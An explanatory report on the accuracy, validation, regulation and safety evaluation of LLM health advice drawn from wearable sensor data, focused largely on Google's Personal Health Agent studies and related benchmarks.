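# Safety and regulation of AI health advice based on wearable sensor data

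## How body-sensor data becomes written health advice, and how it is judged

Consumer wearables are watches, rings and bands that measure the body during daily life. Most record pulse and movement, and some add skin temperature or blood oxygen. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 500 million people own one. The continuous or very frequent body measurements these devices take are called wearable biomarker data.

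For over a decade, the apps that came with wearable devices showed the data as charts and scores, and wearers decided for themselves what to do. Device makers now pass the data to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write answers to open-ended requests. An LLM linked to a person's health data and to tools such as code or search is a health agent. It can tell someone to rest today, eat earlier or see a doctor. Unsupervised advice is advice that no clinician reviews before the user sees it.

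AI health advice based on wearable data can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the language model, and even when every measurement is correct.

### From pulse to advice

Turning a pulse reading into written health advice takes many steps. Suppose a runner sleeps with her watch on. The watch takes a pulse reading at three in the morning, and at breakfast the app tells her that her recovery is poor, probably from stress, and that she should skip today's run.

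A heart-rate reading starts with photoplethysmography (PPG), or optical pulse sensing. A diode shines light, usually green, into the skin, and a detector beside it measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels, which absorbs some of the light, so the reflection dips. The detector records these dips as small ripples on a large steady signal, and their spacing gives the heart rate. Readings become less reliable when the ripples shrink or the sensor moves. The skin pigment melanin absorbs green light, and obesity thickens the skin and lowers the density of its blood vessels. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which signal quality fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin types, and by over 60% between normal weight and severe obesity.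 Tattoos can also affect readings. In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity* (Navalta, Perez and colleagues, 2025), an optical armband worn over tattooed skin misread resting heart rate by 22.9% on average.

Wearable sensors often record no signal because people take the device off, batteries die, or the pulse signal drops out during some activities. *OpenMHC* (2026) and *LSM-2* (2025) both treat these gaps as a normal feature of the data. *OpenMHC* sets AI models the task of filling them, while *LSM-2* describes a model that learns directly from incomplete recordings.

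The maker's algorithm then turns the sensor data into the figures the user sees. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* describes the usual arrangement, in which the device sends raw data to a phone and the phone uploads it to a server that runs the maker's proprietary software. Outsiders cannot inspect that software. Some devices skip low-quality readings, which hides errors without correcting them. Makers also change the software when they like, so a validation result applies only to the version that the researchers tested. While Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues were testing three devices for *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (2025), Garmin pushed three updates to its watch and SlateSafety pushed two to its armband for monitoring workers. Neither company offered a way to refuse the updates.

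A wearable measures heart rate more or less directly, but it has to estimate sleep stages, calories and scores for "recovery" or "stress". A sleep laboratory determines sleep stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, whereas a watch infers them from stillness and from how the pulse slows and varies overnight. Calorie figures come from a formula that uses movement, heart rate, age and weight. Recovery and stress scores are even less direct, because each manufacturer combines several signals with its own formula and no instrument can measure the correct value. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviews 34 studies that tried to detect stress in daily life, where the reference is usually the wearer's own report. It also warns of data leakage, which occurs when recordings from one person appear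 in both the training and test data and make the algorithm look better than it would on a new person.

A signal recorded every minute produces 1,440 values a day, so a program usually condenses the record before it reaches the LLM. *HybridSense-LLM* (Yu and Masum, 2026) reduced heart rate and activity data from 16 adults' Fitbits to daily statistics such as the mean, range and spread, then put these into prompts that asked an LLM to estimate stress, fatigue, readiness and sleep quality. It excluded every seven-day stretch with a missing day. This is a defensible way to get clean data for a study, but it would be risky in a product, because someone with a fever may well take the watch off, and the most informative week would then be discarded. A daily mean can also hide ten minutes of racing pulse.

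Alternatively, the LLM can write code that queries the full record. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 4,084 multiple-choice questions built from the records of 200 real users, each with up to 500 days of daily measurements. The correct answers were computed from the data, and each question had ten options, so guessing scores 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.2% when it read the numbers as text and 71.3% when it could run Python on them. Nearly all of the gain came on questions that required calculation, such as finding a trend or an anomaly, where its score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%. On questions of health interpretation, it rose from 63.5% to 68.1%. Scores were lower when the data was plotted as images (36.6% at best). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 72.9% without code, so not all models are weak at arithmetic, but 13 of the 14 models tested did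 better at interpreting health than at computing from the record.

They also found a subtler fault. Some pairs of signals go together by definition, such as steps and active calories. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress level, one has to look at the person's data to know. GPT-5.4 judged the strength of the relationship correctly in 63.2% of the obvious pairs and 15.0% of the pairs that it had to read from the data, although the relationships were equally strong. On such questions the model was apparently answering from what is generally true of people and paying little attention to the person in the record. (Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 94% on both.)

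The LLM then writes its explanation, which can be false even when the measurement is sound. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, to explain unusual days in the phone and wearable records of US college students. They checked 14,922 explanations for 16 kinds of overreach, such as naming a cause that the data could not support. The models usually described the unusual day and the order of events correctly, but then added stress, fatigue or social withdrawal as the reason. The average explanation contained slightly more than two kinds of overreach. Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the overall overreach score by about 40%. Giving them more data did not reliably help, and GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the richest data than with the sparsest in all three datasets.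 This makes sense because more context supplies more material for a plausible story. Larger models may do better, but that needs to be tested separately.

The last step is what the user does with the advice. Nautilus' *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* gives a hypothetical but realistic example. An AI coach on a watch tells a tired person who fasts 18 hours a day that 12 hours would suit them better. They try it, feel somewhat more energetic and drop their plan to see a doctor, but their tiredness is caused by an underactive thyroid. The sensor data may have been accurate and the advice appears harmless, but it harms the user by leading them to skip the appointment.

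### How accurate the measurements are

Lambe and colleagues cite an estimate that independent researchers have validated fewer than 5% of the metrics that consumer wearables report, and have validated at least one metric on only 11% of devices.

The usual reference for heart rate is a chest strap that picks up the heart's electrical signal. Lambe and colleagues had 34 healthy adults run on a treadmill to exhaustion while wearing a chest strap and a Google Pixel Watch 3. Among the 33 with usable data, the watch read 2.4 beats per minute too low on average, and the mean error was 2.7%. The limits of agreement, the band that should contain 95% of individual differences between watch and strap, ran from 24 beats too low to 20 too high. Two people, with readings up to 61 beats off, accounted for most of that width. Without them, the band narrowed to between 12 too low and 8 too high. The watch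 was good for nearly everyone but useless at times for two runners, and an LLM could not tell from the 2.7% average which kind of user it had.

Calorie estimates are much less accurate, and two papers by one research group show where the error arises. Kostrna and colleagues put four watches on 58 Hispanic adults during a ten-minute ride on a stationary bicycle and compared the watches' heart-rate readings with those from a chest strap. The companion paper, *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026), reports the calorie figures, apparently for the same participants and protocol. It compares them with results from indirect calorimetry, which calculates energy use from the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out.

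| Watch | Mean heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Mean calorie error |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 2.5 | 36% |
| Garmin Forerunner 955 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | 3.4 | 66% |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | 3.9 | 32% |

All four watches measured heart rate within the industry tolerance of 5 beats per minute or 10%. Garmin ranked second for heart rate accuracy and last for calories, while Fitbit ranked last for heart rate and first for calories, so the main source of calorie error must be the formula rather than the optical sensor. Fitbit's good calorie result also depends on the removal of seven readings, about 13% of its trials, that were more than four and a half times the true value. Calorie error grew with body fat on every brand, which is a problem for people who use the number to lose weight.

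The Pixel Watch 3 did better in Lambe and colleagues' treadmill test, with a mean calorie error of 15%, but individual errors ranged from 2% to 49%. *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities* reports earlier laboratory errors of 25% to 70%, above the 10% threshold for acceptable use in daily life. The systematic review *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* describes substantial error as almost inevitable because no watch measures gas exchange.

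Fitness scores have a similar weakness. VO2 max is the most oxygen a person can use in hard exercise, and doctors treat it as a predictor of survival. The Pixel Watch 3's estimates had almost no bias across 26 people, but the limits of agreement spanned 24 units (millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute). Lambe and colleagues note that a difference of 3.5 units is associated with an 11% difference in the risk of death. A public health department could use the average, but if a health agent congratulates one user on a two-unit gain, that gain is probably measurement noise.

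Sleep researchers compare wearables with polysomnography, the overnight laboratory recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, recorded 62 adults for one night each while they wore two to four devices. Fifty-two were men, and some had suspected sleep apnea. All six devices detected over 90% of sleep but only 29% to 52% of time awake, because lying still produces motion readings similar to those of sleep. People who wore the Garmin Vivosmart 4 were awake for an average of 42 minutes after first falling asleep, but the watch reported an average of 4 minutes.

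For sleep stages, the study used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The devices scored between 0.21 and 0.53, with the Apple Watch Series 8 highest. In a 2023 comparison of 75 people, summarised in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, the same model was in the lower group, which scored between 0.2 and 0.4, behind Google, Samsung and Fitbit watches. Brand rankings from samples of this size are not very reliable. Schyvens and colleagues also lost all or part of the data from 15 of 35 Apple nights and 18 of 43 Garmin nights, even though staff charged and synchronised every device. Rings are also better at detecting sleep than at classifying its stages. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, another review, gives the third-generation Oura Ring about 94% accuracy for detecting sleep and cites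 53% for sleep stages.

Good studies disagree on whether skin tone affects the accuracy of wearable heart-rate monitors. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) tested a Fitbit Charge 5 on 25 young adults. They found no difference at rest, but during hard cycling the mean error was 3.5 beats per minute for light skin, 14.9 for medium and 16.5 for dark. Mulholland and colleagues measured pigment in 28 adults with a colorimeter instead of sorting them by eye. They found no added error for an Apple or a Garmin watch, and about one beat per minute for the SlateSafety armband. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* also reports generally no variation across skin types.

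Part of the conflict may come from how researchers clean their data. Mulholland and colleagues removed extreme outliers before calculating the error, and 56% to 62% of those outliers came from the 36% of participants with dark skin. Missing readings also came disproportionately from these participants on two of the three devices. In Hung and colleagues' data, the spread around the 16.5-beat average was larger than the average itself, which fits occasional large failures better than a steady offset. Most likely, optical sensors work about equally well across skin tones most of the time but lose the pulse more often on dark skin during hard exercise. All of these samples are small, however. Kostrna and colleagues also found a higher heart-rate error in their darkest-skinned group, which had four people, and found no clear effect of skin tone on calorie estimates.

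A larger gap concerns illness. Lambe, Hung and Mulholland and their colleagues all excluded people who took medicines that affect the heart, and Mulholland's group also excluded people with high blood pressure. Beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse, so a formula that converts pulse into effort or calories will give wrong results for people who take them, even if the sensor is perfect. There is at least some evidence for sleep, where *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a review of reviews, cites larger errors for an early Fitbit in people with disordered breathing during sleep. Glucose sensors and cuffless blood-pressure estimates need their own reference comparisons.

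### Four questions about one piece of advice

A company that calls its health agent accurate could mean that the measurement is right, that the interpretation of it is right, that the advice is safe for the person who receives it, or that following the advice improves health. Each claim needs a different kind of study, and support for one is little evidence for the others.

Analytical validation tests whether a device or algorithm measures what it is claimed to measure, by comparing it with a reference method. The treadmill and sleep-laboratory studies above are examples. A good study reports the spread of individual errors as well as the average, how much data was missing, and the software version.

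To test interpretation, researchers need records for which they know the correct reading. Lee and colleagues computed the correct readings, but to do so they had to discard every case with ambiguous data, which is the kind real users bring. Zhu and colleagues used another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge free-text explanations, and checked the scoring rules on a sample of 100 explanations. People also find open-ended text hard to judge, and two human reviewers agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75% of the sample.

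If the interpretation makes a claim about disease, it also needs clinical validation, which is evidence that the output is correct and useful for its stated health purpose in the people who will use it. The intended users matter because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the disorder is among them. For example, an alert might catch 95% of people with a heart rhythm disorder and wrongly flag 1% of people without it. If one user in a thousand has the disorder, then among 100,000 users the alert finds 95 true cases and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in ten is correct. In a cardiology clinic, where perhaps a third of patients have the disorder, almost all of the alerts would be correct.

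Safety depends on facts that may not be in the sensor data, such as pregnancy, kidney disease or medication. A heart patient may have to keep their pulse below the level at which the heart muscle runs short of blood, so a target that suits a healthy runner could injure someone with an identical watch record. The practical first test is to give the system cases that include such hazards and have clinicians who know the full history judge the replies, including what they leave out. This testing will still miss rare harms. If none of 300 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of users). Only postmarket monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about performance and harms after release, covers enough users to detect rare harms.

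Showing that the advice improves health requires a randomised trial that measures a health outcome. Nautilus quotes a graphic designer who followed the suggestions of the coach built into her Whoop band, slept more, drank more water and felt more balanced. She may be right that the coach helped, but people tend to seek advice when they feel bad, and many of them would have improved anyway. Comparing users with non-users does not solve this, because people who follow a coach differ from those who ignore it. An informative trial would give everyone the same device and randomly assign who receives the LLM's advice, so that any difference in blood pressure, weight or injuries comes from the advice and not from wearing a watch.

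### Three legal positions

A product's intended use largely determines how much of this evidence its maker must produce before selling it. Intended use is the purpose the maker gives the product through its claims, labels and design. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same optical sensor can therefore serve both a fitness feature that shows how hard someone trained and a medical feature that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

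A product may not legally be a medical device. An app that counts steps and encourages people to walk more, without reference to any illness, can fall outside the definition, in which case its maker does not have to prove to the FDA that it works. Other products meet the definition, but the FDA chooses not to apply certain requirements to them. This is called enforcement discretion, and because it is a policy, the FDA can change it without a new law. The US policy on general wellness products, which applies to low-risk products meant only to support a healthy lifestyle, can cover both kinds. The FDA does not regulate these products in practice and does not need to decide whether each one is a device.

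The remaining possibility is that the product is a regulated device. Its maker then has duties after sale, and many such devices must also pass premarket review, in which the regulator checks their safety and effectiveness. A common route is 510(k) clearance, which lets a maker sell a device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. That comparison does not always require a trial that measures health outcomes, so clearance alone does not show that users become healthier.

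Consumer wearables are generally not medical devices, but several smartwatches have clearance for detecting atrial fibrillation, so the same watch can have a regulated function and an unreviewed calorie count. An LLM that reads both reports them in the same paragraph and the same confident tone. It also makes intended use harder to define, because some users will ask a fitness coach about chest pain, whatever its maker claims it is for.

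## Google's Personal Health Agent: expert ratings of advice from Fitbit data

Google's Personal Health Agent is a research prototype that answers health questions from a person's Fitbit record, blood tests and questionnaire answers. It is not the coach in Google's consumer health app. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) describes the agent and how it was tested. Health experts and ordinary users spent 1,350 hours on the tests and produced more than 7,000 ratings, which the researchers call the most comprehensive evaluation of a personal health agent so far. The size of the evaluation makes it a good case for examining how much expert ratings can establish about the safety of such advice.

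Google's researchers built two simpler systems in 2024, before the Personal Health Agent. PH-LLM is a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for sleep and fitness coaching. Its developers tested it on case studies with wearable data, but they used narrow questions and did not closely examine its numerical reasoning. PHIA (Personal Health Insights Agent) is a single LLM that can write code and search the web. It handled a wider range of numerical questions, but its developers did not test its medical knowledge or its ability to hold a coaching conversation. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, presents the new system as a way to close these gaps.

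### One question, three agents

Google's researchers sorted 1,370 questions that people had typed into Google Search, Gemini, the Fitbit forum and an experimental Fitbit chatbot. Most people wanted general health knowledge, an explanation of their own data, wellness advice, or help with a symptom. A single LLM did not handle all of these requests well, so the researchers divided the work among three LLM agents with different instructions and tools. Another LLM, the orchestrator, assigns the work and combines the results.

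In the preprint's example, a user asks what their biggest sleep problem is and how they can improve. The orchestrator identifies what kind of help the user wants, then picks a main agent and any supporting agents and writes a narrower question for each. For a request to improve sleep using recent data, the health coach agent leads and the data science agent supports it. The orchestrator adds the domain expert agent when the answer also requires knowledge about sleep.

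The data science agent first writes a plan in ordinary language, covering which nights to include, which columns to use, how to treat missing values and what to calculate. It then turns the plan into Python code and runs it. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again, up to five times. It can also compare the user with others of the same sex and age group. In the example, the system reports that deep sleep makes up about 12.7% of the user's sleep and that their readiness score, Fitbit's measure of recovery, averages 48.9.

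The domain expert agent puts such figures in a medical context. It can search the web, a US government collection of biomedical research and a database of public statistics, repeating the search until it has enough evidence to answer. The sample reply compares the user's deep sleep with a recommended 20% to 25%, and cites the National Sleep Foundation for the claim that getting little deep sleep can affect readiness.

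The health coach agent uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work out their own reasons for changing and what stands in their way. Early versions either gave advice before they knew enough or kept asking questions without giving any. The researchers therefore added separate modules for deciding when to make a recommendation and when to end the conversation. In the example, the coach holds back its advice and asks about bedtimes, routines and whether the user wakes up rested.

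Before the reply goes out, the main agent checks the draft for errors, gaps, and questions that the user's data could already answer. The orchestrator then saves the user's goals, obstacles and preferences for later turns.

The sample reply still has faults. It asks when the user goes to bed and wakes up, which a Fitbit records, and the final check is meant to remove such questions. The deep-sleep figure is weak evidence, because the watches that Schyvens and colleagues tested agreed only poorly to moderately with a sleep laboratory on sleep stages. A shortfall of seven percentage points could easily be sensor error. The agent says the two low numbers are probably related, but this is partly true by definition, since Fitbit calculates readiness partly from recent sleep. The data science agent can handle missing or misrecorded values, but a wrong sleep stage looks like any other value in the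 table.

### The people behind the test data

Most of the tests used data from WEAR-ME (Wearables for Metabolic Health), a Google study of 1,165 people who linked their Fitbit accounts, had a blood test and filled in questionnaires about their background and health history. Their Fitbit data could go back three months before they joined. The agent had no access to other medical records, such as doctors' notes.

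WEAR-ME participants had to wear their device day and night on at least three of every four days, and the researchers excluded people with short, unreliable or very incomplete records. An ordinary user's data would be patchier, and most users would have no recent blood results to upload, so the agent had better data than it would usually get.

The team worked with clinicians to identify the ten most common health profiles in the study, which ranged from healthy people training for a goal to people with high blood pressure or diabetes. They picked five participants at random from each profile to create 50 personas. Primary-care physicians helped write a background story and a health need for each persona, so the personas combine real measurements with partly invented personal details.

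### Getting the numbers right

LLMs are unreliable at reasoning about numerical time series (measurements ordered in time). Lee and colleagues' test showed that writing code helps a great deal with calculation, but the model still has to decide what to calculate. The question "Am I getting more fit?" doesn't specify a period or a measure of fitness, so the model can choose a bad interpretation and then write code that calculates the answer to it correctly.

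To test this step, Heydari's team wrote a rubric of 26 criteria for scoring analysis plans, covering matters such as the time frame, data handling and choice of statistics. Ten data scientists used it to score 141 plans, and the team then built an autorater, an LLM that imitates human scoring. The autorater's scores agreed well with the experts' (an intraclass correlation of 0.838, where 1 is perfect agreement). The data science agent's plans averaged 75.6% on the autorater's scoring, against 53.7% for plans from Gemini 2.0 Flash without the agent's structure.

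The largest difference was in checking whether the record held enough data to support the analysis. The agent scored 66.5% on this, still well short of full marks, and plain Gemini scored 5.3%. The check matters for safety because users can't tell from an average alone whether it covers two nights or thirty. The gain partly reflects the study's design, since the designers had listed this check among the agent's tasks and the rubric then rewarded it. The result is still useful, because a model that almost never checks for missing data will give confident answers based on very little.

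For the coding test, seven data scientists used 25 highly rated plans to write 173 checks of whether a program gave the right output, including when data was scarce. The agent's code passed 75.5% of the checks on the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for plain Gemini. The rate of data-handling errors, which usually ruin the whole calculation, was 11.0% for the agent and 25.4% for plain Gemini.

Retries raised the agent's pass rate only to 79.0%. The agent retries when its code crashes, so retries don't catch code that runs but returns a wrong number. The experts had also rewritten each plan as an exact specification before the agent saw it. In real use the agent would have to write the plan too, and its planning mistakes would add to its coding mistakes, so probably more than one in five final answers would be wrong.

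The main tests all used Gemini 2 models, which Google has since replaced. Heydari and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT and Claude models and found that the agent structure helped there too. The benefit of planning before coding may therefore carry over to newer models, but the percentages will not. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well without code in Lee and colleagues' test, which suggests that newer models need less help with arithmetic.

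### What physicians thought of the health summaries

Gemini, the base model, scored 81.8% on more than 2,000 exam questions in endocrinology, cardiology, sleep medicine and fitness, so medical knowledge was not its main weakness. The domain expert agent scored 83.6%. The agent did less well at diagnosis. The researchers gave it descriptions of common symptoms from 2,000 people who had also reported the diagnosis they eventually received. Its first suggestion matched that diagnosis in 46.1% of cases, 4.7 percentage points better than an earlier Google system. An LLM judged whether the diagnoses matched, and some of the reported diagnoses may have been wrong.

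In another test, 17 laypeople compared answers to 50 questions that mentioned personal details such as age, diabetes or kidney disease. They judged 96.9% of the agent's answers trustworthy, against 38.7% of plain Gemini's, but saw little difference in the answers' relevance or use of the person's data. They also found the agent's citations more credible, which may explain the gap in trust. Their trust is poor evidence of safety, because people without medical training can't be expected to notice that an exercise plan is wrong for someone with heart disease.

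The best evidence on safety comes from five physicians who compared health summaries without knowing which system had written them. The domain expert agent and plain Gemini each wrote summaries for 30 WEAR-ME participants, three from each health profile, using their questionnaires, wearable data and laboratory results.

| Physicians' judgement of the summaries | Domain expert agent | Gemini alone |
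|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Connects different kinds of data | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| Comprehensive | 96.4% | 64.2% |
| Credible citations | 77.6% | 42.7% |
| Useful or very useful overall | 65% | 30% |

The physicians also reviewed the agent's summaries for safety. They rated the potential harm as none or minimal in 83% of summaries, mild in 15%, and moderate to severe in 2%. Heydari and colleagues rightly call the potentially harmful share "non-trivial". About one summary in six could have done some harm, even though the agent had unusually complete data and no confused or misleading questions to answer.

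These percentages are based on few cases. The preprint reports 300 annotations for this test, from five raters who each assessed two systems' output for 30 people. If the safety figures are shares of the agent's 150 ratings, then 2% is three ratings. Three physicians may have objected to the same summary, or each may have objected to a different one. In the first case, one person in 30 would have received advice that most of the panel considered dangerous, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6.

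Physicians also predicted the potential harm rather than observing actual injuries. Many users would ignore a bad suggestion or mention it to a doctor before acting on it. But if a popular product gave 100,000 people one such summary each and the 2% rate held, about 2,000 summaries would carry a risk of moderate to severe harm.

The main text gives these harm figures only for the agent, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the agent was safer than plain Gemini. The agent's summaries were more comprehensive and useful, but a longer list of findings and suggestions can also contain more errors. The physicians' preference for the agent does not establish that it was safer.

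The prototype's protections are disclaimers in its instructions and a cautious policy for replies about symptoms. Heydari and colleagues propose that future versions detect high-risk questions and either refuse them or hand the user over to a clinician. They also want to limit health searches to curated sources such as the World Health Organization and PubMed. They note that such measures would need testing for unnecessary alarm as well as false reassurance. A harm review could rate an agent as very safe even if it were of little use because it sent every user to a doctor.

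### Why experts saw larger differences than users

The researchers tested the health coach agent with 31 people, who each talked to it and to a plain Gemini coach about a topic of their choice. Three coaching experts later read and rated the conversations. The agent's relative advantage over plain Gemini was 3.5% in the users' ratings and 10.2% in the experts'. Users preferred the agent on five of six coaching themes, but only its lead on active listening was statistically significant. The experts preferred it on all six, and every lead was statistically significant. On whether the coach empowered the user, experts chose the agent 69.9% of the time and users chose it 48.4% of the time.

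The live test of the full agent followed the same pattern, comparing it with PHIA, which the team had rebuilt on the same Gemini models, and with a version in which all three agents answer separately and the orchestrator merges their replies. The researchers recruited 45 people aged 21 to 67 and matched each to a persona with a similar health profile. Participants studied the persona's data and story, then played that person in a conversation of up to 15 minutes with each system, without knowing which was which. The order of the systems varied.

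Twenty-one of the 45 users (46.7%) ranked the full agent first, 13 chose the version with separate answers and 11 chose PHIA. Random choice would have given each system about 15 first-place rankings, so the users' preference was modest. Three experts who read the transcripts ranked the full agent first in 66.7% of their comparisons, compared with 20.7% for the version with separate answers and 12.6% for PHIA. Across the rated qualities, the full agent's advantage averaged 4.6% among users and 17.1% among experts.

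Heydari and colleagues suggest that users can tell whether they enjoyed a conversation but may not recognise whether the agent applied a coaching method correctly. A friendly reply with a vague goal can feel as helpful to a user as one with a specific, achievable goal, but a coach will notice the difference. This explanation is plausible, and the role-play probably made it even harder for users to judge the advice. Someone playing a person with diabetes has no memory of that person's week, so they are less likely to spot errors in the analysis.

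However, the experts' ratings are also biased. The three experts who judged the coaching test came from a group of 11 whose interviews had supplied the six themes, so they were checking whether the agent behaved as they and their colleagues had recommended. The larger gap in the experts' ratings therefore probably reflects both better judgement and a design that follows their preferences.

The disagreement means that user satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice is safe. A company that monitors only star ratings and complaints would miss much of what an expert can see. But the experts in the live test were poorly suited to finding medical hazards, since two specialised in fitness and one in sleep. Their questions covered the clinical validity of the advice, which a physician should judge. Physicians reviewed one agent's summaries for harm, but they did not review these conversations,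 in which the coach turns findings into recommended actions.

### What the tests could not show

Heydari and colleagues note that they measured the quality of conversations and short-term performance, not whether anyone changed their habits or became healthier. Only trials of coaching with real users can measure those outcomes. All the wearable data came from Fitbit and Pixel devices, so the results may not hold for other brands. The researchers also call for tests with older adults, people with disabilities and speakers of other languages.

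Even a carefully matched participant could not respond as the real owner of the data would. A real user has lived with their illness and could be harmed by bad advice. They may also hide symptoms, follow only part of the plan or return a week later taking a new medicine.

The team also admits that using LLMs as graders is a weakness. Autoraters' scores can be affected by the order, formatting, length or source of a text, regardless of its quality. Both systems in the planning test ran on Gemini, so any bias toward the grader's own model family should have affected them about equally. Bias toward long, well-organised text is a bigger concern because the agent's structure produces organised plans. The check against human scores reduces this concern but does not remove it.

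More than half of the 1,350 hours, 770, went into rating 150 conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user. The preprint relied on these conversations to test the whole system, and the *Nature* paper added the live test. The ratings differed in the same direction in both tests, which supports the ranking of the three systems. But an LLM following a script is probably clearer and more cooperative than most human patients. The safety evidence comes from the physicians' work on the summaries, which took 77 hours.

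Slow replies would be a problem in practice. In the simulated conversations, the full agent took an average of 205 seconds per reply, or about four replies in 15 minutes, compared with 36 seconds per reply for PHIA. The researchers told participants in the live test to ignore delays, but users who wait over three minutes for each reply may stop before the coach has asked about their medication.

### Defining harm and rating it consistently

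The physicians' figures of 83%, 15% and 2% mean little unless different raters understand harm in the same way. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, December 2025) describes another Google team's approach to this problem, a framework that covers safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation (SHARP).

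Under SHARP, a clinical rater assumes that the user believes the reply and acts on it, then judges how severe the resulting harm would be, from none to severe, and how likely it is. These two answers lead to an overall rating that runs from innocuous to severely harmful. Separating severity from likelihood helps developers because a small chance of a heart attack calls for a different response than a large chance of sore muscles. The team reserved safety ratings for 15 physicians and scientists, some of them Google employees, and left helpfulness and tone to 18 general raters.

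Winslow and colleagues also measured how much instructions and training improved agreement among the general raters. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.05 without written guidelines, barely above chance, and 0.75 with detailed guidelines. In a separate comparison, guidelines alone gave 0.22 and interactive practice with feedback gave 0.80. The two figures for guidelines differ so much that neither should be taken as typical. Agreement about harm probably also depends on instructions and training, and the clinicians still had to settle some disagreements by discussion.

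The team applied the framework to Insights explorer, the experimental Fitbit chatbot whose users had supplied some of the questions for the Personal Health Agent. They wrote 19,490 test queries, some openly hostile and others seemingly innocent, to draw out unsafe replies. The queries covered hateful or sexual content, harassment, requests for personal information and dangerous content. This mainly tests resistance to misuse. The clinical raters had to catch a different kind of hazard, such as a sincere question from someone whose kidney disease makes ordinary diet advice risky.

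Google then released the chatbot in stages, and 13,300 people used it over five months. Interviews, diaries and surveys showed that users wanted more types of data, found some answers obvious and often did not know what to ask. These findings about the product are useful, but they come from volunteers who pay for Fitbit's premium service, and they do not measure injuries. SHARP provides a clear way to ask about harm, but the paper gives no figure for how many replies the clinicians rated harmful, so it does not establish how safe the chatbot was.

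### Whether more health information makes advice safer

A physician can judge a reply only against what is known about the person, and a wearable record leaves out most diagnoses. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions from the sensor data could supply some of this missing information. Their model, SensorFM, learned general patterns from more than one trillion minutes of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. Smaller models built on it predict 35 traits and conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

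In the clinicians' test, published in May 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three health summaries for each of 31 real people. One used only demographics and daily wearable figures, another added SensorFM's predictions, and another instead added the person's actual results and reported diagnoses. Four clinicians rated each summary on harm, context, personalisation, justification and relevance without knowing which data it was based on, giving 1,860 ratings.

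Summaries written with SensorFM's predictions scored significantly better than the basic ones on all five questions, including harm. The model and the people were the same and only the information changed, so the extra information must have made the difference. The harm review of the Personal Health Agent has no such controlled comparison in its main text. The result also suggests that some unsafe advice comes from not knowing about a condition, which better writing would not fix.

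The researchers found no significant difference between summaries based on predictions and those based on the actual results (p = 0.396). This is too weak to support their conclusion that the predictions are comparable to the real diagnoses for this purpose, because a test with 31 people can easily miss a difference. The clinicians also saw limited background and could not ask questions, so a summary based on a wrong prediction may have looked as sensible as one based on the actual results. A wrong prediction would be worse for the person than none, because the agent would confidently discuss an illness they do not have or overlook one they do.

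Average scores can hide such cases, because the mean may still improve if predictions make 30 summaries slightly safer and one much more dangerous. Narayanswamy and colleagues say that the predictions are for screening and tracking and do not replace a diagnosis. They also acknowledge that the results of their single-reply test may not apply to conversations.

### Automating the safety check

Physicians cannot read every reply from a popular health agent, and developers change prompts and models far more often than they can convene a panel. To address this, Google introduced an automated grader, RubricsTree, in June 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built it from more than 100 yes-or-no checks, arranged in a tree from broad topics to specific points. Eight health researchers and engineers and one physician developed the checks after reviewing about 4,000 questions from real users. For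 each new question, an LLM selects the relevant checks and another LLM call answers them. Narrow checks, such as whether the reply refers to a necessary test result, leave less room for opinion than a broad question such as whether the reply is safe.

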